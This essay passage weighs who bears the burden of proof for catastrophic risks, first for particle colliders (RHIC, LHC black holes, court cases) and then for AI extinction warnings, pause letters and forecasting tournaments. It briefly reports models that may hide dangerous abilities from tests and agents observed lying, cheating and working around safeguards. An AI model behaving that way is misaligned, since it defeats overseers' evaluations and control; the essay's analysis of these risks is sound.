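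De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was wrong, because the threshold formula requires the same multiplication of p by L. Kent himself gave a better reply, which is that a bound is not an estimate. "At most 120 deaths" is compatible with no deaths, and Kent accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. He objected that the reviewers had presented the bound as sufficient on its own, when it wasn't.

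Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, under which a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable. Scaled to the world's population, this gives 10^-15 per year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10^-22. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, based his limit on the risk from asteroids. He put the yearly chance of an impact large enough to end human life at about 1 in 100 million and was willing to accept a man-made risk ten thousand times smaller, or 10^-12. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly set his limit at three in a million for the first atomic bomb test. That would answer Rudner's question about the project's scientists, although Hans Bethe, one of them, thought Compton had made up the figure.

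Compton's limit allows a risk billions of times higher than Kent's, and no further physics could show which limit is right. The answer depends on how much people value the discoveries and how they weigh future lives, and particle physicists have no special authority on either. The reviewers made that choice for everyone else when they called a number comfortable. Kent conceded that the benefits of an experiment might justify some risk, but a laboratory that made this argument could no longer call the risk negligible.

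Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome and a former head of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts' unanimous conclusion. But it disturbed him that most of the colleagues he consulted seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Some of them had reason to be annoyed with the press. In *Doomsday Fears at RHIC*, Gutierrez (2000) blamed alarmist journalism for frightening people with implausible scenarios. Calogero agreed that an alarmed public might block good research, but he thought that scientists who tried to manage public opinion would make more mistakes and eventually lose the public's trust. He proposed that, before a laboratory had spent too much on a risky experiment to turn back, a "blue team" should assess it and a "red team" should try in earnest to prove it dangerous. He also wanted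 reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but admitted that the people who know most are often the keenest to see the results.

### Slow black holes and dense stars

Brookhaven's panel had ruled out black holes with a short calculation. But *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's confidence. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at tiny distances, and CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), might make black holes.

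A CERN panel answered in 2003 that any black holes a collider produced would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had observed this, and William Unruh, a physicist whose own work supported the prediction, published doubts about how well founded it was, though he still thought the effect almost certainly real. In 2007 CERN set up a new safety group of five physicists. All five came from CERN's own theory division, according to *The Black Hole Case*, a law professor's account of the dispute (Johnson, 2009).

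One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to study what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. A new black hole would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus and would grow only when it ran straight into a particle. It would need billions of years to threaten the Earth in a universe with seven or more dimensions, but might need only 300,000 years in one with five.

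So Giddings and Mangano went back to cosmic rays and met the problem that Dar and his colleagues had found with the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might stay. They needed something dense enough to stop the fast-moving black holes. Neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, are dense enough, but their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions might be weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, burnt-out stars roughly the size of a planet, are less dense, and many have strong fields too, but Giddings and Mangano identified eight with suitable mass, magnetism and age. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should have destroyed these stars long ago.

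Giddings and Mangano worked carefully and openly admitted the weakness of the earlier argument. Johnson shows that their conclusion was stated more strongly at each stage of CERN's review. They had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) said that black holes posed "no conceivable danger". The committee that advises CERN's governing council then described the work as "excluding any possibility" of danger and cited the survival of the Sun, which Giddings and Mangano had not relied on.

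Few people could check these arguments. John Ellis, a member of the safety group, thought the full paper might be too hard even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Professional bodies in the United States and Britain endorsed the safety group's report, but their members were also physicists. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist working as a German civil servant, posted a critique in August 2008. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days to his argument that black holes might behave differently from their model. Johnson reports that, as of late 2009, they had not answered his other argument, that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs as well.

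### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number like that describes what follows if the reasoning is correct, and no human reasoning is so reliable that it fails only once in 10^40 attempts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point exact. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

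P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed)

A safety report gives only the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

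It is reasonable to estimate that one in a thousand such arguments fails. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case, which relied on the Earth's survival as evidence. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can observe only a universe in which their planet has survived. Their corrected upper bound on the risk was still reassuring, at less than 10^-12 per year.

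Nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and the formula's result depends heavily on it. The table varies that chance and keeps the other two figures from the example.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to choose a very low figure for the LHC without a substantive argument. They may have been too quick, because a mistake in the white-dwarf calculation would not make black holes dangerous. The black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly, and physicists had separate reasons to doubt each step. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that Giddings and Mangano had layered several arguments so that one could fail without the others failing.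 This helps only to the extent that the arguments are independent, and they shared a good deal of physics.

Anyone can also apply the formula to any claim, even the claim that dropping a pencil is harmless, because the argument for it might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works because nobody has described how a pencil could destroy the Earth, whereas critics of the collider had described a mechanism. The answer then depends on how plausible the mechanism is, which the formula can't determine. The formula applies equally to arguments for danger, so a critic who is 99% sure of catastrophe should become much less confident after allowing for mistakes. It does show that a laboratory can't settle the question by quoting a tiny probability.

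### Why no court weighed the physics

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii in 2008. They could not reach CERN through the court, so in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* they relied on a law that requires the US government to study the environmental effects of its major projects. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because the American contribution to the LHC was too small for the law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, noting that the United States did not control CERN.

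Other plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a case because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short e-mail without reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the substance in February 2010, when it declined to hear a complaint against the German government. It held that a general distrust of physical theory was not enough to make a catastrophe plausible, however large the feared harm. This put the burden of proof on the critic and was a sensible answer to Pascal's mugging, but the court did not examine the evidence from white dwarfs.

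Johnson argues that American judges have the power to stop an activity merely because it is dangerous. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway that feared a coal mine would cause a landslide, declaring that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the usual tests for expert evidence would not have helped a judge who took the LHC case. American courts ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but only the destruction of the Earth could have confirmed the critics' theory. Courts also ask whether a scientific community generally accepts the theory, but in this case that community's own conduct was in dispute.

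Cost-benefit analysis fares no better, as Johnson shows with a calculation by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a one in a million chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years, which gives an expected loss of $500 million. Subtracting that and $1.7 billion in running and building costs from $2.1 billion in benefits left a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and the yearly benefit, which Posner had admitted was a guess, from $250 million to $350 million. The result was a net gain of $1.1 billion.

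### Judging the panel instead of the physics

Johnson proposes that a judge who can't assess the physics should assess the people and institutions vouching for it. The judge would look for four kinds of weakness: defective theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence.

His history of the colliders contains evidence on each. The theory had changed. Physicists at first ruled out the possibility that colliders could make black holes, and later planned to study them. The work contained errors, some of which Kent found, and CERN's advisory committee overstated the findings of a paper it was supposed to check. Physicists also had reasons to be biased, because thousands of careers depended on the LHC and they remembered that Congress had cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993. In a talk to CERN staff before the start-up, Ellis said he worried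 less about the LHC harming humanity than about humanity harming the LHC.

A judge could investigate all this with documents and cross-examination, much as Feynman did at NASA. The physicists have a good answer to the charge of bias, since they live on the Earth too and had no wish to destroy it. That rules out recklessness, but people who want a result can still sincerely underrate its risks. A more serious difficulty is that a record of corrected errors may be a sign of healthy criticism, since a field that nobody checks will have fewer errors on record. A judge also can't infer from a panel's failings how likely the disaster is. Those failings seem a good reason to order a new review by people with no stake in the collider, but a weak reason to shut it down.

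Calogero noticed that some of the particle physicists who wanted outsiders to leave them alone also insisted on outside oversight of genetic engineers. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already tried such oversight. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists move genes from one organism to another, and some scientists feared that it would create new germs. The city council asked for a pause and set up a review board of local residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal safety guidelines and some extra conditions, and the council made this law in February.

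Cambridge had advantages that a citizens' panel on the LHC would have lacked. Eminent biologists disagreed in public, so the residents could hear each side's best case from people who understood it. The city also had authority over the laboratories and could choose among degrees of containment. Colliders also offer some middle options that don't require a court to decide whether the Earth is in danger. Plaga suggested raising the LHC's power in small steps, and Kent had proposed cautious early experiments at RHIC.

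### What safe operation shows

Ellis told his CERN audience in August 2008 that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group was right. An electrical fault then delayed the first collisions until November 2009. By July 2012 the LHC had produced enough data for CERN to announce the discovery of the Higgs boson.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than Ellis implied. It counts against a fast and likely disaster, but Giddings and Mangano had themselves calculated that a black hole might take 300,000 years to do its damage. RHIC was about to enter its fifteenth year of service when Gizmodo's *Could a juiced-up particle accelerator destroy the Earth?* described new warnings about an upgrade. If the true risk had been one in a thousand per year, which nobody would accept, the chance of fourteen years without a disaster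 would still have been 98.6%.

Both colliders ran safely, but their measurements are better evidence of safety than that fact alone. CERN's 2008 review used RHIC's data to strengthen the case that heavy-ion collisions do not make strangelets. The physicists were very probably right that both colliders were safe, but CERN's review process was better than Brookhaven's. CERN's reviewers published a fix for a known gap in the safety argument and answered at least some of the criticism, while Brookhaven's director announced the conclusion before his panel reported.

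## The 2023 argument over warnings of human extinction

Nearly all physicists thought the colliders were safe. But when AI researchers began to warn in 2023 that their technology could lead to human extinction, the most eminent people in the field disagreed with one another. Neither side could point to a natural experiment like cosmic rays, so much of the argument was about who had to prove what.

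The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write safety protocols, which outsiders would oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not stop. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures.

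The letter put the burden of proof on developers and made a halt the default, but its standard of proof was unclear. A footnote defends "beyond a reasonable doubt" by citing international principles under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker test. The laboratories would also have helped to write the rules for judging them, and the letter did not say what would happen if the six-month pause ended before the rules were ready. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute nine days later, admitted that the work would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments before a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but none of the leading AI laboratories followed their example.

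A second statement, published on 30 May, was a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found such worries hard to voice and that a short statement might help. But the sentence gave no probability, and it did not specify who bore the burden of proof, what standard they had to meet, what should happen if the question stayed unresolved, or who should judge. A chief executive could therefore sign it and carry on as before. The press release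 described the signers as "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems, but the signatures showed only that the signers were worried.

### Why developers should prove safety

Two years before signing the pause letter, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that the burden of proof was on developers, who must show that their AI is safe whatever it can do, whatever it learns and however long people use it. He admitted that this was a very high standard. Nobody can show that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, he wrote, and a highly capable AI would be harder still. He thought the best anyone could hope for was "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", so by his own account developers could never meet the burden he gave them.

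In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a web forum post, Akash (2023) made a more practical proposal. Some people who worked on tests for dangerous abilities assumed that a model was safe if testers found nothing wrong. Akash instead wanted companies to produce evidence of safety and a government body to review it, much as the FDA does with drugs. Akash argued that extinction would be far worse than years of delay, that companies have more money, staff and access than outside testers, and that tests may miss dangers, especially if a model has an incentive to hide them.

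The risk from dangers that tests miss is easy to underrate. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the tests catch six out of ten dangerous models and never flag a safe one. A model that passes still has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. That is less than half the original 10%, but well above the 1% threshold that applies if a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as losing the model's benefits.

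Price reached a similar conclusion by considering the consequences of being wrong. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, had dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering". Price replied that some of the field's leading scientists had given these warnings, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of its standard textbook, and that the journal could not have had comparable expertise on the other side. He said he was not taking a side on the risk itself, but argued that dismissing it required great confidence and that *Nature* had no basis for such confidence.

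That is a fair criticism of the editorial, though Price's own suggestion for an acceptable risk is shaky. He offered the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for AI, but nobody has said what the AI equivalent of a flight is. If it is the release of one model, a thousand releases at that rate add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, or 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

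### Why those who warn should prove danger

The economist Tyler Cowen disliked the editorial too, complaining in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that it dismissed the danger without engaging with the arguments. But he told those who were worried to publish formal models in peer-reviewed journals, because they were asking others to accept "one of the most radical conclusions of all time". According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also thought them too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

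Opponents of a pause also pointed out that inventors have usually been free to build first, and that governments have added controls once they saw the harm, as they did with leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT. Even American drug companies did not have to show that their products were safe until 1938. If every inventor had faced that burden, many useful technologies might never have appeared. Letting the public judge safety might make things worse. When pollsters asked people in 20 countries about genetically modified food, more called it unsafe than safe in nearly every country, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

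These examples also show that waiting can do harm, since lead and asbestos harmed people for decades before governments acted. Waiting for evidence of harm makes sense when the harm arrives gradually and people can still correct it, but those who warn about extinction deny that either condition holds. A list of inventions that humanity survived also cannot include one that caused extinction, and Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the safety case for RHIC.

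Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, made the most careful case for this side in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They described three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of people losing control of an AI more capable than they are. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, and well-informed people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

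A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster will greatly overestimate the risk of rare disasters, reporting 1% for something with a one in a million chance. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fault affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens the score on those by about a hundredth of a point under a standard scoring rule. The average loss is about one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves each score by about a third of a point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that an examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart.

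They concluded that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, since a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They added in a footnote that the "burden of evidence" is asymmetric, meaning that people who want restrictions must answer the charge that their estimates are too high. They left aside reasons the estimates might be too low.

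They are right that a figure such as 10% has no authority by itself. But showing that nobody can estimate the probability does not show that it is small. In practice, their rule also keeps the default, which in 2024 was to permit. One reader, commenting on the essay, asked how they could be so sure of their own forecast that restrictions would probably increase the risk if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

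### Whether a demand for proof is a ban

Some of Akash's critics said that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a law that demanded one would in effect ban AI development. Officials who did not want a ban would have to accept a substitute, such as a six-thousand-page file that only companies with compliance departments could produce. Or they might ask for proof of something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, for example that a model never prints a racial slur.

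This objection defeats Yampolskiy's standard, and perhaps also the pause letter's if "reasonable doubt" means what it means in court. But developers could still bear the burden of proof under a lower standard. The FDA, for example, doesn't require a drug company to prove that its pill can never hurt anyone. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* suggested the phrase "burden of evidence", and expected that in practice a company would report how hard it had tried to find problems with its model. Another commenter preferred aviation as an example, saying that the FDA had kept safe and effective medicines from patients. *Affirmative safety* (2024) developed the idea further, proposing that developers present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds, as manufacturers do in other high-risk industries.

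Even with a sensible standard, the evidence may be poor. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but predicts that emphasizing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe for a stated use) will mostly produce bad ones. It also explains why the burden matters when there is little evidence either way. "The companies can't show that this is safe" and "nobody has compelling evidence of danger" can both be true of the same model, but the first sounds like a reason to pause and the second like a reason to go ahead.

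Some supporters of a pause proposed dividing the burden. Critics would have to show that a kind of technology could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and once they had, each developer would have to show that its own system was acceptably safe. On this view, builders of nuclear weapons owed the public evidence against accidental explosions before any city had been bombed. This seems better than giving the whole burden to either side, because critics would need only the sort of evidence they could have, and makers of harmless software would not have to prove anything. The two sides still disagreed about whether critics had met their burden, since most of the arguments for danger in 2023 were abstract.

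### Pascal's mugging

The mugger in Pascal's mugging can answer any doubt by promising more, which takes him no effort. If the victim thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, the mugger promises something worth more than a billion times the victim's wallet.

Yampolskiy came close to this argument when he wrote that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", seems to count against scepticism. But the same reasoning supports the opposite policy. He called safe superintelligence a possible solution to all the other threats to human existence, so there must be some tiny chance that delaying it would let a pandemic or an asteroid wipe out humanity. If both policies risk an infinite loss, multiplying probability by value gives no reason to prefer either one.

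Most of the people who issued warnings in 2023 did not need this argument. Price called the mugging objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster were "very far from tiny". The blogger Scott Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. At that figure, restriction is justified if the catastrophe is more than twice as bad as the lost benefits, which hardly anyone would deny. So the objection works only against people whose estimates are tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's question, where the estimate comes from, is the right one for Alexander.

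### Uncertainty and the missing numbers

Alexander gave his figure in an argument with Cowen. Five days after the date on the pause letter, Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, just as no one in Gutenberg's time predicted the scientific revolution or the wars of religion. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He added that destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society holds together, so people who dwell on the future talk themselves into pessimism.

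Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander then tried to repair Cowen's argument. It might rest on past cases, since a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone. But Alexander counted the appearance of each cleverer human species as a case too, and said that each one wiped out the species before it. The argument might instead be that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but anyone can make a danger look small by listing more harmless outcomes. Or Cowen might be assuming there is no danger because none has been proven. Some doctors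 did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander was right about the fallacy, but his own rule for total uncertainty doesn't work. He said a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the starship would then give 50% to the aliens killing everyone, 50% to their enslaving everyone and 50% to their flying past, which adds up to 150%. The result depends on how a person divides the possibilities, which is the fault Alexander had found in Cowen's argument.

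His quotations also left out Cowen's best argument, which was that standing still was not an option because the long period of stability that Americans were used to was ending anyway, China would go on building AI, and no international agreement was in prospect. On this view people had to choose between two uncertain futures, and only one of them came with the benefits of AI. This is a serious reason to doubt that a pause would remove much of the danger. But it depends on predictions about China and diplomacy, and Cowen also predicted that the good would "considerably outweigh" the bad. A radical agnostic cannot consistently make any of these predictions. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* noted that real uncertainty about safety would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

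Alexander also challenged Cowen to say what he meant by a "distant possibility", which could be 33% or 1%. Neither of the 2023 statements contained a number either, and Yampolskiy offered only "non-zero". Appealing to the burden of proof lets people take a firm position without giving an estimate that might embarrass them later. Narayanan and Kapoor refused on principle, because they thought a made-up number misleads officials. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting company.

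People who refuse to put a number on the chance of extinction still make a judgement about it when they support or oppose a restriction. Someone who opposes a restriction that would prevent extinction, and who thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as losing the benefits the restriction would block, is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 1%. That person can admit this and say what evidence would change their mind without claiming to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.5%.

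### Motives and eminent names

Both sides also attacked their opponents' motives. Nature's editors wrote that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and an article in Scientific American accused AI companies of using frightening language to misdirect regulators. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* described how large companies could instead benefit from regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that the government license companies to train AI models, which would protect large companies from small rivals. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat", although he had signed the pause letter.

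Companies might well want one kind of regulation and fear another. But if warnings of extinction are said to serve them both by preventing regulation and by bringing it about, the theory fits anything they do, and no one can use it to judge whether the warnings are true. Howard (2023) made a better objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power. People can assess that claim without knowing why anyone proposed the licences.

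On the other side, Yampolskiy compared the AI industry to tobacco companies that had assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He wrote that people whose careers and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be dangerous. This is plausible, but people who study the danger also have careers at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that stating a high probability of doom had become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. Price, who criticised *Nature* for questioning scientists' motives, had signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason to place the most trust in claims that outsiders can check.

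Each side also had famous scientists. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the proposition that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. LeCun and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton.

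Bengio and Tegmark thought that AI more capable than people might arrive within 5 to 20 years. LeCun gave a similar range for human-level AI but said that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not reach it. He denied that there was an existential threat, on the grounds that engineers would solve the problem of control. His opponents wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would work on it. These positions are closer than they sound, because LeCun took for granted the work that his opponents were trying to bring about. Mitchell disagreed more deeply, since she thought that dangerous AI was not in the foreseeable future and that talk of it distracted people from misinformation and bias.

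The proposition stated neither a probability nor a date, so two people who both put the risk at 1% could have voted on opposite sides. The burden of proof was just as unclear. LeCun claimed that a machine nobody had built would be safe, and under symmetric skepticism that claim needs as much evidence as Tegmark's claim of danger. LeCun had an outline of a design, which is more than a hunch but much less than the tests that Akash wanted from companies.

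In a Bloomberg column, *Who are the real AI experts?*, Cowen asked whose expertise counted. He noted that national security specialists regularly deal with serious dangers and that he had not seen many of them resign to warn about AI. This is weak evidence, since most of them work on threats they are assigned. By comparison, Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Cowen's more interesting claim is that people fall back on their general outlook, such as how robust they think societies are, and that nobody is an expert on which outlook is right.

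Yampolskiy thought that most AI researchers were the wrong experts, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. When told that most AI researchers were not worried, he replied that truth is not decided by vote. Yet he had opened his paper by citing a "broad consensus" on the importance of AI risk, with open letters as evidence. He was inconsistent in counting expert opinion only when it supported him, and a sceptic who counts LeCun's prize but not Hinton's makes the same mistake.

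In Collins and Evans's terms, machine-learning researchers have contributory expertise on what AI systems may become able to do. Whether people would lose control of those systems, and whether societies would recover, depends on other fields as well, and nobody has experience of the whole problem. *Existential Risk?*, a newsletter response to the extinction statement, expressed respect for scientists who had signed it and bafflement at their fear. A split like this can't produce an estimate of p, but it makes the danger hard to dismiss as a fantasy. When several of the people who know a technology best think it could be catastrophic, its critics have gone a long way towards showing that the danger is plausible.

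### Science's rules of evidence and a court's

Several participants have kept to their positions. In a February 2026 statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, Tegmark wrote that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act. Holly Elmore, who had called for moving the burden of proof onto AI companies, founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI. She has also spoken at a protest to "Stop the AI Race", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Narayanan and Kapoor have renamed their newsletter "AI as Normal Technology". In an interview quoted in the Stanford blog post *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world.

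Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, but in 2026 she sympathised with them and explained why by comparing science to a court. Courts tell jurors to ignore some useful evidence, such as rumours about where the defendant was that night. Scientists likewise don't treat a claim as established until the evidence is strong enough to persuade people who started with different views. Cotra wants to keep these rules because she expects that governments acting on weaker evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

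But the rules are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the Earth, and the first report of the United Nations climate panel appeared 94 years later. AI is changing faster than researchers can measure it. A randomised trial by the research organisation METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down a little. When METR tried to test the tools of late 2025, the trial design no longer worked, because programmers left the study or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that applying science's usual caution to AI will prove fatal.

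She has some hope because the evidence has improved. As late as 2023, people debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision. Companies have since done all three, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task. These examples don't show how likely extinction is, but researchers can now study some of what was previously argued in the abstract, and it is harder to say that critics are only speculating.

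A judge can also halt the demolition of a building before the trial, on evidence that might not win the case, because nobody can undo a demolition. The six-month pause would have been a similar temporary measure, and it needed less proof of danger than a permanent ban would. But a judge who grants a temporary order also holds a hearing on whether to make it permanent, and the pause letter named nobody with the authority to hold such a hearing.

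## Forecasters and worried experts try to settle their disagreement

Well-informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments should not rely on such estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether the estimates would move closer together if people had time, money and good opponents. It ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

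### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. The other 80 were experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally.

Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted accurate predictions and also explanations that would make other people's predictions more accurate. The institute offered cash prizes, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize for it. In a research proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the psychologist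 Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had addressed this problem with "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters earn points for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. This works if the best way to predict careful people's conclusions is to think carefully oneself, but if both groups share a mistake, they earn points for repeating it.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the figures for all causes. The expert figures for the risks from AI are from the AI specialists.

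| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

If extinction would be 99 times as bad as losing the benefits of AI, the threshold is 1%. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it, so it matters a good deal which group a government believes.

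Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. That is more comfortable to do when no result will prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This counts against the worried side, but the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

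There are also more mundane explanations. Some participants recalled already being tired by the time the two groups met. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI risk and had too little time to absorb them among all the other questions.

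### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The institute tested Alexander's explanation in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

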